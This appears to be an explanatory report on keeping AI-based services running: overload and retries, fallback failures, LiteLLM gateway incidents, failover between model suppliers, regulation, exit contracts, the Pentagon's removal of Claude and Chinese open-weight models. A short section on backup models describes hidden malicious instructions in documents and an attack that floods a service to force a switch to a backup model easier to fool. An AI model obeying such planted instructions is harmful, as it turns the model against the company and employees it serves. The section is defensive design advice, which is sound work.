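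Limiting the number of retries is sensible but not enough, since clients in the example above already stopped after five. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined a similar simulation, with a capacity of 35 requests per step and a normal load of 30. Making clients wait longer after each failed attempt removed the problem. Having the server handle new requests before retries was better still, because it added no delay.

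A company that runs its own language model can control the request queue as well as how long its clients wait, while customers of a hosted model control only their own waiting time. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026) cites an engineer's load test of vLLM, a program for serving language models, in which retries after an eight-second timeout raised the load by 35%. The engineer then limited the queue to 150 requests, dropped less important requests first, and made clients follow the server's instructions on when to retry.

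A language model server can also stay overloaded after a burst of traffic ends, even without retries. The server stores its calculations for text it has already processed, so that it doesn't have to repeat them at every turn of a long conversation. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) describes how a burst of traffic can push these stored calculations out of memory. The server must then redo them for every session, which keeps it too busy to catch up. Suspending some of the existing work restored normal service far more reliably than turning away new work, because the sessions already running were sustaining the overload.

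Brooker (2021), an engineer who writes about distributed systems, agrees with earlier researchers that engineers should remove the feedback loop, not just the event that triggered it. But he warns that changing a system's policy during overload creates separate modes of operation, which are hard to reason about. A circuit breaker makes this kind of change, so the company needs to test the assistant with the breaker both open and closed.

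### Backups that fail when they take over

Amazon engineers almost never use fallback, according to Jacob Gabrielson's AWS article *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, which defines it as using a different mechanism to get the same result. His 2019 blog post of the same title traces the argument to a 2006 internal memo, "Modes Considered Harmful".

The main evidence is an Amazon outage from around 2001. The website had begun to show shipping speeds beside its products, and each web server kept them in a cache, a store of recent results. If its cache failed, the server queried the central database instead. This worked for months. Then the caches all failed at about the same time, every server queried the database, and the database locked up. This took down the whole website, along with Amazon's warehouses worldwide, which needed the same database. Without the fallback, the website would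 only have stopped showing shipping speeds.

Huang and colleagues use figures to explain why this happens. A database that can answer 300 requests a second can support 3,000 a second if a cache in front of it answers 90% of them. If the cache fails under that load, the database receives ten times what it can handle.

Gabrielson's wider objection is that fallback code runs only when other things are already going wrong. Engineers can rarely recreate those conditions in a test, so mistakes in the code may stay hidden for years. He also asks why a company would not use the fallback all the time if it were good enough. He would rather spend the effort making the main route more reliable.

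LiteLLM's treatment of Redis resembles the design that failed at Amazon. When the breaker opens, checks that normally use Redis go to the gateway's main database. Jaffer argues that the database can handle them because the breaker prevents a surge of delayed requests. Without it, 100 copies of the gateway might each wait 30 seconds for a slow Redis, then all query the database at once, putting 100 times the usual load on it. The breaker prevents that surge, but the database still has to handle Redis's checks until the outage ends. Jaffer doesn't publish a measurement of that load, so operators should test it by switching Redis off at a busy time.

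Some fallbacks carry little risk. In January 2026, a formatting mistake made LiteLLM's list of model prices unreadable, so gateways used an older copy stored on the same machine. LiteLLM reports that some users lost cost tracking for newer models for about 20 minutes, but that no requests to models failed. A local file cannot become overloaded, and slightly old prices do little harm. Gabrielson's case is therefore strongest against fallbacks that move a heavy load onto something other systems need.

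A backup model supplier may be unable to handle the traffic when the main supplier fails. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) ran 100 conversations at once and simulated a failure of the main supplier. The backup was a free Gemini account limited to 15 requests a minute. The test system retried each rejected request after exactly two seconds, so the conversations could together send 3,000 requests a minute. The system eventually ran out of network connections and crashed.

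Pandey and Singh, who work for the gateway company Metriqual, replaced the fixed wait with

wait = min(30, 2ᵃ + r) seconds

where a is the number of earlier attempts and r is a random number between 0 and 1. The waits are then 1–2 seconds, 2–3, 4–5, 8–9 and so on. They call this solution necessary and sufficient, but the numbers don't support "sufficient". At 15 requests a minute, 100 requests need nearly seven minutes, while their system gives up after five attempts, in well under a minute. Most of the conversations would still have failed. The successful runs that they report used Anthropic as the backup. Longer waits stopped the crash, but only a larger quota could have made the Gemini account a working backup. The random part is also small, so the requests would return in bunches. Choosing the whole wait at random would spread them more evenly.

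Gabrielson answers his own objection by proposing to run both routes all the time. This tests the backup constantly, and he no longer calls it fallback. For the assistant's reduced service, this requires almost nothing extra. If the assistant always displays the passages beside the written answer, employees use the fallback every day, and an outage removes only the answer. The assistant can likewise combine keyword results with the embedding model's results in every search.

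The second supplier is too expensive to use constantly, so the company depends on the regular tests and yearly trial already in its plan. These should cover a slow supplier as well as one that has stopped responding. An engineer can delay every reply by 30 seconds and check whether the breaker opens, whether employees get their passages, and whether anything else stops working.

### Faults in the code that handles failures

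Gabrielson's examples predate language models, but LiteLLM's 2026 reports describe the same problem in a current AI gateway. Twice, code meant to help the gateway survive a fault turned the fault into an outage.

In April, several customers' databases briefly stopped responding. The gateway tried to close its old connection before opening a new one, and this step froze the whole program, typically for 30 to 120 seconds. LiteLLM had deliberately left the database out of its health check so that a database fault would not make a server look dead. But the health check ran in the same program and could not reply, so Kubernetes treated the servers as failed and killed them. A time limit on the reconnection did not help, because the program could not enforce it until the frozen step ended.

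LiteLLM now ends the old connection's process directly. In a reproduction of the fault, the slowest health check took more than ten seconds before the fix and 53 milliseconds after it. Operators can limit such damage by using one check to decide whether a server should receive requests and another to decide whether to restart it, since restarting a gateway cannot repair its database. LiteLLM also offers a version that runs management work, such as spending reports, separately from requests to models.

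In the September outage, one customer's model supplier kept failing while Redis was unreachable. The gateway kept retrying and stored a short record of each failed attempt. A one-line change in August, meant to hide passwords and keys in these records, made each new record copy the earlier ones, so the total roughly doubled with every retry. At that rate, one kilobyte grows in 25 steps past 27 gigabytes, the largest single block of memory the gateway requested. Because Redis was down, an error handler also wrote the growing record to the log on every request. One process reached 61 gigabytes, and the operating system killed gateway processes dozens of times over three days.

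LiteLLM's incident report says the outage required both faults together, but *v1.100.1*, the notes for the repaired release, says either fault alone could trigger the memory leak. The incident report is more detailed and probably explains the crash better. The Redis circuit breaker had been on by default for months, but it limits time spent waiting, and the damage came from recording the errors. The repaired version keeps only the four latest attempts for each request.

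LiteLLM had already merged a fix on 3 September, but two days later it released the faulty version as stable without the fix. A team that tests one fault at a time could easily have missed the problem too. A system with six components has six single faults to test but 15 pairs. Testing every pair may be too much work, but the company should at least test a model supplier failure together with a failure of each part that handles errors, such as the log or the spending tracker.

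### Moving a conversation to another model

*ContinuityBench* is also the main controlled measurement of failover between language models. Pandey and Singh wrote 150 artificial conversations, each of which began with a fact, such as the user's favourite cuisine, and continued with unrelated talk. Then the user asked about the fact, and at that moment the test disabled OpenAI's model and sent the request to Anthropic's. They ran the set five times, which gave 750 failovers for each method:

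| What the backup received | Answers that recalled the fact |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 744 of 750 (99.2%) |
| Only the last question | 0 of 750 |

The zero result was inevitable, because nobody can answer such a question without the earlier messages. Pandey and Singh contradict their own description of the gateways LiteLLM and Portkey when they present the second method as standard practice. Both gateways resend the same request, which in the usual format already contains the whole conversation. The useful finding is that a second supplier's model can continue a short conversation almost perfectly if it receives every message. The conversations had at most 11 messages and used no tools, so the result doesn't extend to an agent halfway through a long task.

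Applications lose the conversation during a fallback if the supplier stores it and they send only the newest message with a reference number. The document assistant should therefore keep its own copy and send it each time. It must also keep conversations separate. An early version of the *ContinuityBench* software kept them all in one shared store, and with 100 conversations at once, the success rate fell to about 28% because the backup received pieces of other people's conversations. In a real company, this could show one employee another's confidential contract.

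Even two accounts with the same supplier may not be interchangeable. OpenAI's Responses API can return a model's reasoning in encrypted form, which the application sends back with the next question. Only the organisation that received the encrypted reasoning can use it. In February 2026, LiteLLM found that its gateway was sending some follow-up questions to accounts belonging to a different organisation, where they failed. First questions always worked, so the fault would not have shown up in a quick test.

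LiteLLM's repair marks each encrypted item with the account it came from and sends the next question to that account. A second repair in March did the same for streamed answers. This fixes the routing but ties the conversation to one account. If that account becomes unavailable, the application has to remove the encrypted items and continue from the visible messages alone.

Differences between suppliers can also raise costs without causing any errors. In July, the gateway LiteLLM changed how it translated requests from Claude Code for Claude models on Amazon Bedrock. Some older models rejected system messages in the middle of a conversation, so LiteLLM moved those messages to the front. This changed the beginning of each prompt, and Anthropic discounts repeated text only up to the first change. Every response was still correct, but the share of text that qualified for the discount fell from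 about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and customers' spending rose two to three times.

The prices explain the increase. Text read from the cache costs 0.1 times the normal price, and storing new text for five minutes costs 1.25 times. If every miss leads to new storage, the average price of the input is:

- at 90% hits: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.25 = 0.215
- at 35% hits: 0.35 × 0.1 + 0.65 × 1.25 = 0.85

Input therefore becomes about four times as expensive. Output costs the same as before, so the total bill rises by less. One customer noticed the problem two days after the release, and the repair came four days later.

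Switching to a backup supplier has a similar effect, because the backup has stored none of the earlier text. The company should allow for this when it sets the backup's spending limit. A limit based on normal prices could cut off the backup during an outage.

### Whether the backup should have the same powers

A backup that answers every request may still be a worse or less safe model. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) separates loud failures, which produce errors or crashes, from silent ones, which look like success. One silent failure involved tool calls, the structured instructions a model uses to make a program do something, such as open a file. When LiteLLM passed on several tool calls from Ollama, a program for running downloaded models, it numbered them all zero. The receiving program then joined two separate instructions into one unreadable text. A company that used Ollama only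 for its backup would have first met this bug during an outage.

Models also differ in what they refuse. The backup might decline to summarise a contract for hazardous chemicals that the main model handles, or it might obey hidden malicious instructions in a document when the main model would ignore them. A system prompt written for one model may not restrain another as well.

The backup should therefore pass the same tests as the main model or receive fewer powers:

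| Test | Powers if the backup passes | Powers if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Regression questions | Writes answers | None, and employees see passages only |
| Documents with hidden instructions | Reads all permitted documents | Reads only documents that the company wrote |
| Choice and format of tool calls | Proposes the same actions as the main model | No tools |
| Actions with lasting effects | Same approval rules as the main model | An employee carries out the action |

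A backup model that resists all 200 hidden instructions in a test could still fail on as many as 1.5% of similar ones (95% confidence limit), and attackers will also look for instructions unlike those in the test. If they know that the backup is easier to fool, they might force the switch to it by flooding the assistant with questions until it hits the main supplier's rate limit. Limiting each employee's share of the quota makes this harder. Permission checks should run in the company's own software, where they apply whichever model is answering.

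Some safety checks run only on one supplier's service, so an application loses them when it switches suppliers. In October 2026, LiteLLM reported that Anthropic was moving the safety classifier for Claude Code's automatic mode from the user's computer to Anthropic's API. A team that sends Claude Code's requests to a different supplier during an outage needs to find out whether the classifier still runs. If it doesn't, the team should turn automatic mode off and have a person approve each action.

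A supplier can also switch requests to a weaker model within its own service. Anthropic announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) that safeguards in Claude Fable 5 would do this for some requests. This can make the service safer, because a weaker model gives less help to someone who intends harm. But an ordinary customer whose question resembles a dangerous one may get a poorer answer, or one from a model that is easier to mislead.

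Ordinary regression tests may never trigger this switch, so the company should add legitimate questions on sensitive subjects, such as its contracts for chemicals or security testing, and record which model answered when the API reports it. If the assistant has tools, their permissions should be safe for the weakest model that might receive the request.

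## Rules, contracts and exit plans

A supplier knows before its customers do when it has moved requests to a weaker model or found an intruder in its systems. The document assistant's developers can change permissions or cancel keys only after someone tells them what happened, and they can switch suppliers in an orderly way only if the old one keeps serving them during the move. Both the notice and the continued service depend on the law and the customer's contract, since hashes and firewalls cannot provide them.

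### Which rules bind whom

| Rule | Whom it binds | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 (information for downstream companies) | Suppliers of general-purpose AI models | Applies since August 2025; older models have until August 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 25 (supplier agreements) | Makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and their suppliers | Originally due in August 2026; EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone it to December 2027 or later |
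| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of software and connected products | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; most others from 11 December 2027 |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Applies since 17 January 2025 |
| EU Data Act (switching) | Cloud and similar services | Applies since 12 September 2025 |
| UK rules on critical third parties | Suppliers to the financial sector that the Treasury designates | Rules in force since 1 January 2025 |
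| US procurement memoranda | Federal agencies | Reach suppliers only through contracts |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework; Coalition for Secure AI papers | Nobody, unless a contract adopts them | Voluntary |

The United States has no general law like the European ones. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to guard against dependence on one AI vendor, for example through contract terms on moving data and models elsewhere. In January 2026 it withdrew a government-wide requirement for software suppliers to sign a standard statement about secure development, and let each agency decide what to require. NIST, the US standards institute, recommends planning for the failure of outside AI systems, but its framework has no legal force of its own.

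### What suppliers must disclose

Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, the supplier of the assistant's language model must give documentation to companies that build the model into their own systems. The documentation covers the model's intended tasks, the formats and maximum length of its input, its licence, and the type and origin of its training data. Suppliers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to answer requests for further information within 14 days in most cases. But the Act sets no notice period for changing or retiring a model, so customers depend on each supplier's retirement policy.

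The duty does not cover most models released under a free and open-source licence. The assistant's embedding model would probably fall outside it anyway, because it only produces vectors and is unlikely to count as general-purpose. So for downloaded models, the law adds little to the information the publisher chooses to put on the model's page.

Article 25 will require the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical help the maker needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

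The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to keep a machine-readable software inventory, but the inventory only has to cover "top-level dependencies". If the company sold its assistant, it could meet this minimum by listing the dozen packages its developers chose and leaving out nearly 90 others. It would have to show the inventory to authorities on request, but not to customers. A buyer that wants the full list would have to require it in the contract.

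### Who must warn whom

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. It must send these to a national cyber security team and to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, but the Act sets no deadline in hours for doing so.

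Even 24 hours is too slow for an attack like the second one on LiteLLM, in October 2026, when the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials within hours. Customers warned the next day could still have cancelled their keys and rebuilt their machines, but the warning would have come too late to keep the package out.

The UK rules require a designated supplier to report serious incidents to the regulators and to the financial firms that use it. The duties apply only after the Treasury designates a supplier, and a year after the rules took effect it had designated none. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

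### Who must be able to leave

DORA has the most detailed rules on leaving. Suppose that the company were an insurer whose staff used the assistant to settle claims, a function important enough that its failure could seriously disrupt the business. The insurer would have to:

1. check before signing how hard the supplier would be to replace, and how much it already depends on that supplier;
2. record the contract in a register of all its technology suppliers, which its supervisor can inspect;
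3. obtain contract terms on audits, on notice of developments that could affect the service, and on a transition period at the end;
4. write an exit plan, test it and review it periodically.

These duties fall on the insurer. If a model supplier refuses the terms, the insurer has to find another supplier or avoid using the model for important functions.

European supervisors also oversee suppliers that many financial firms share. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops AI models. An insurer that used Claude through Amazon would therefore have had an overseen supplier in the chain, while one that bought it directly from Anthropic would not.

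The Data Act helps customers outside finance switch cloud providers. A customer can start switching with at most two months' notice, the move should normally take no more than 30 days, and from 12 January 2027 the old provider may not charge for it. Hosted models probably count as cloud services under the Act. But a customer can take only its own data, not the supplier's weights, so a company that fine-tuned a hosted model would keep its training examples but lose the tuned model.

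### Contract terms worth asking for

The terms below are a starting point for the contract on the assistant's language model:

| Subject | Term | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Change and retirement | The supplier gives 90 days' notice before it retires or redirects a model, and 14 days' notice of other changes likely to affect answers. For urgent safety changes, it gives notice within 24 hours afterwards | Leaves time to run the regression tests |
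| Incidents | Within 24 hours of discovering that an intruder may have reached the customer's data or keys, the supplier says which ones and when, and adds details as it learns them | A first warning should not wait for a complete investigation |
| Audit evidence | Every year, the supplier provides an independent security report, an AIBOM that names parent models, and a list of its subcontractors and data centres | Exposes shared causes of failure |
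| Data return | Within 30 days of the contract's end, the supplier returns documents, training examples and logs in a common format, then deletes its copies | Prevents the loss of material needed to set up a successor |
| Tested exit | The supplier continues the service on the same terms for up to 180 days after either side ends the contract, unless the law forbids it, and supports one exit test a year | Covers a supplier that decides to drop the customer |

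A company of this size will rarely get all of these from a large model supplier. It can still compare suppliers' published terms against the list, or buy through a cloud provider it already has a negotiated contract with. Notices should go to a shared mailbox that several people read.

The company needs a backup even if its contract provides compensation for outages. If it pays €2,000 a month and the contract credits 10% of the bill after a long outage, it gets €200 however much work the outage delayed. Most of the assistant's hundred packages come free from people who have promised nothing, so the company has no contractual right to a warning from them.

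### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The US Defense Department ordered its own exit from its main AI supplier, Anthropic, in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeal court's opinion, traces the dispute to contract terms. Anthropic prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Department demanded a licence for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused.

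| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 March | The Department notifies Anthropic that it is a supply-chain risk, with immediate effect |
| 6 March | The Department's chief information officer orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 17 March | Its chief AI officer expects to need more than a month just to start the transition |
| 31 August | Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI portal |
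| 2 September | The 180 days end |
| 10 September | About 90% of classified work has moved to other models |
| 5 October | The BBC reports that the Department has stopped using Claude |

The March estimate comes from Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The September figure comes from Emil Michael, the Department's technology chief, in Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). The whole exit took about seven months, roughly one month over its limit. In *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, 정 (2026) cites the BBC and attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems.

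Scientific American gives three reasons why such work is slow. Engineers have to remove each integration separately, a replacement needs security approval before it can run on a classified system, and staff who know how the old model tends to fail must also learn the new one's weaknesses. The document assistant has one integration and no classified data, so only the third reason applies fully to it.

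The Department seems to have replaced Claude without serious disruption, though the evidence comes from people with a stake in the result. Palantir, whose Maven system had used Claude to analyse military data, now offers models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Its technology chief said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*), but Palantir sells the ability to switch models, so it had good reason to say so. Michael told reporters that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT, but nobody has published a measurement.

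One official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed features missing from GenAI.mil, such as access to email and the ability to build agents. A different model would not have supplied these, so the comparison is not good evidence that exit reduces productivity.

Claude also kept working while the Department moved away from it, an advantage many customers would lack. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the Department required Anthropic to continue the service for up to six months while banning other contractors from using Claude. McNamee, in *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*, summarises reports that Claude remained in use in the military campaign in Iran. The case therefore shows how long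 a large organisation needs for a planned move, but not that it could cope if a supplier stopped without warning.

Michael concluded that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of who was right in the dispute, because any supplier might fall behind its competitors.

### Two courts, two answers

The Department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In late August, a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" and saw no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

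The Washington majority accepted that the Department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing authorised military tasks, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its views on safety. Every customer of a hosted model risks unannounced changes, and the Department feared a deliberate one. A supplier with no objection to military uses has less motive to make such a change but may have the same technical ability.

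On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to agree because, since 2018, it has reversed three major panel rulings that had favoured the executive.

Customers could not wait for the courts to rule, because the California judgment came almost six months after the designation took effect and the Washington court had refused in April to suspend it. Contractors also did not know how far the designation reached. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had said that companies working with the military could do no business at all with Anthropic, while Anthropic replied that he had no such authority. TechNet (2026) and other trade associations told the court that the designation imposed significant compliance burdens on the industry. After the September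 ruling, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely.

If the final rule allows contractors to keep Claude in systems that don't serve the Defense Department, a contractor with an accurate inventory can show which systems do and remove Claude only from those. Without an accurate inventory, it may have to remove Claude everywhere to be safe, which would cost more.

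### Chinese open-weight models

Companies that download a model's weights have less to fear from the supplier, but a government can still forbid them to use the model. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026). In the foreword, they compare these models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress spent $5 billion to "rip and replace". They warn that removing a deeply embedded technology takes years.

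The committees studied three companies. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives the main findings:

- **Airbnb** runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts.
- **DoorDash** had deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it had spent at least $5,000 each. It estimated that one model, embedded in a larger system, would take six months to replace. It could leave most of the others almost at once.
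- **Anysphere** built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified it.

DoorDash's estimate does not support a forecast of years, at least for a single company that knows which models it runs. The foreword itself puts replacing models derived from Chinese ones at "months of work". The chairmen's argument is stronger for finding those models, because people can copy, adapt and rename a model and build it into other products, as Anysphere did, and its later users may never learn where it came from. Finding them across a whole economy could well take years, since most models on Hugging Face lack usable information about the models they were derived from.

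Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen therefore recommend an AI bill of materials and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. These recommendations are not law. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation that any of the three companies had broken the law, though it reviewed only parts of the report.

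The case for using these models rests mainly on cost and control. In their letter to DoorDash, included in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the chairmen acknowledge that the models can offer competitive performance, lower prices and more customisation. DoorDash sends simpler code reviews to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and harder ones to Claude Fable 5. ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test* reports that in DoorDash's own tests, this pair performed better and cost less than the Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 it was using. Because DoorDash changed both models at once, the tests do not show how much of the improvement came from Kimi.

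A company that holds the weights can also keep using them if the developer raises its prices, changes the licence for later versions or closes down. If the only concern is losing a supplier, a downloaded Chinese model is therefore safer than a hosted American one. The committees accept that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

The committees counter that the models' behaviour and security may differ in ways that ordinary tests miss. That is possible with a model from any country, but the chairmen give reasons to be particularly suspicious of these, including Chinese state support for the developers. Part of their evidence is in a classified annex that outsiders cannot assess. They also expect dependence on the models to become more expensive, because some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and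 Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), in a Chinese state newspaper, quotes industry experts who call the inquiry political and predict higher costs for American companies and consumers. The newspaper has an obvious interest in the matter, as do the chairmen, but the prediction about costs is reasonable. According to House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the committees considered whether American companies must choose between expensive domestic models and cheap Chinese ones, and concluded that the United States lacks a competitive alternative.

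A company can prepare for either outcome without settling this argument. It can use a Chinese model where the model is quick to replace, record its origin, and avoid building it deeply into products for government customers.

### Planning for different kinds of exit

The reason for leaving determines how much time the company has and which backups are any use:

| Reason for leaving | Likely warning | Service during the move | A backup that may not help |
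|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier retires the model | Usually 60 days to six months | Continues until the date | The same model on another platform, if it retires there too |
| The supplier raises its prices or changes its terms | Whatever the contract provides | Continues at the new price | A reseller that passes the increase on |
| The supplier fails or cuts the customer off | Perhaps none | Stops | Anything that needs data held only by the supplier |
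| A government excludes the supplier | 180 days inside the Pentagon; possibly less for contractors | Depends on the order | The same model bought through a cloud provider |
| A government forbids a downloaded model | Depends on the law | Works, but may be illegal | A renamed or fine-tuned descendant |

The fourth row is easy to overlook. A company that buys Claude from both Anthropic and Amazon is protected against an outage at either, but an order against Anthropic's products could cut off both sources at once.

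An exit plan can be short, but for each use of a model it should state who can order the move, what the replacement is, which tests the replacement must pass and how long the last trial took. If the supplier promises 60 days' notice and moving the document assistant took 45 days in a trial, the company has 15 days to spare. If the trial took 75 days, the company needs a longer notice period, a simpler system or a replacement that is already running. DoorDash's experience suggests spending most of this effort on the one or two models that other software has been built around.

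### What supervisors say about concentration

Financial supervisors have warned for several years about dependence on a few AI suppliers. In 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the largest economies, listed it among the main ways AI could threaten financial stability. In a survey that year, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that outside suppliers provided a third of financial firms' uses of AI, up from 17% in 2022. The three most frequently named model suppliers accounted for 44% of all model suppliers named, and the top three cloud suppliers accounted for 73% of all cloud suppliers named.

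These percentages are two years old and measure how often firms mentioned a supplier, not how much work they gave it. They still show why supervisors worry about more than each firm's own plan. If 200 banks name the same backup supplier, each plan may pass its test and still fail when every bank switches at once. No bank can see this risk from its own records, but a supervisor with all 200 registers can if the registers list the backups and the companies behind each supplier.

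Heavier duties could also make concentration worse. Large suppliers can afford to answer audits and negotiate special terms for financial customers, but a small one may stop serving those customers, leaving supervisors with better documentation on fewer companies.

### Whether the duties reduce incidents or recovery time

No published study seems to have compared the number of incidents, or firms' recovery times, before and after any of these laws began to apply. DORA has applied for less than two years, and the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties for less than three months, so it is too early to expect a clear result from either.

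In a 2024 rehearsal run by European supervisors, about 1,000 financial firms submitted the registers of suppliers that the rules demand. Only 6.5% of the registers passed all 116 data-quality checks, though half of the others failed fewer than five. Later registers should be better, since this was a rehearsal and many of the errors were probably easy to correct. But as with signatures on Maven Central, a mandate can more easily make companies produce a document than ensure that it is reliable.

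The Pentagon's experience is the most informative example for exit plans, and it supports the duty to test them. The Department could order a move and require its supplier to keep working, yet it needed over a month to begin. An earlier trial would probably have revealed many of the integrations and approvals that caused the delay.

Supervisors could soon measure properly whether testing exit plans shortens outages. DORA requires financial firms to report major incidents and keep exit plans, so supervisors could compare how long similar outages lasted at firms that had tested their plans and at firms that had only written them. They would have to allow for the likelihood that careful firms both test more and repair faults better.
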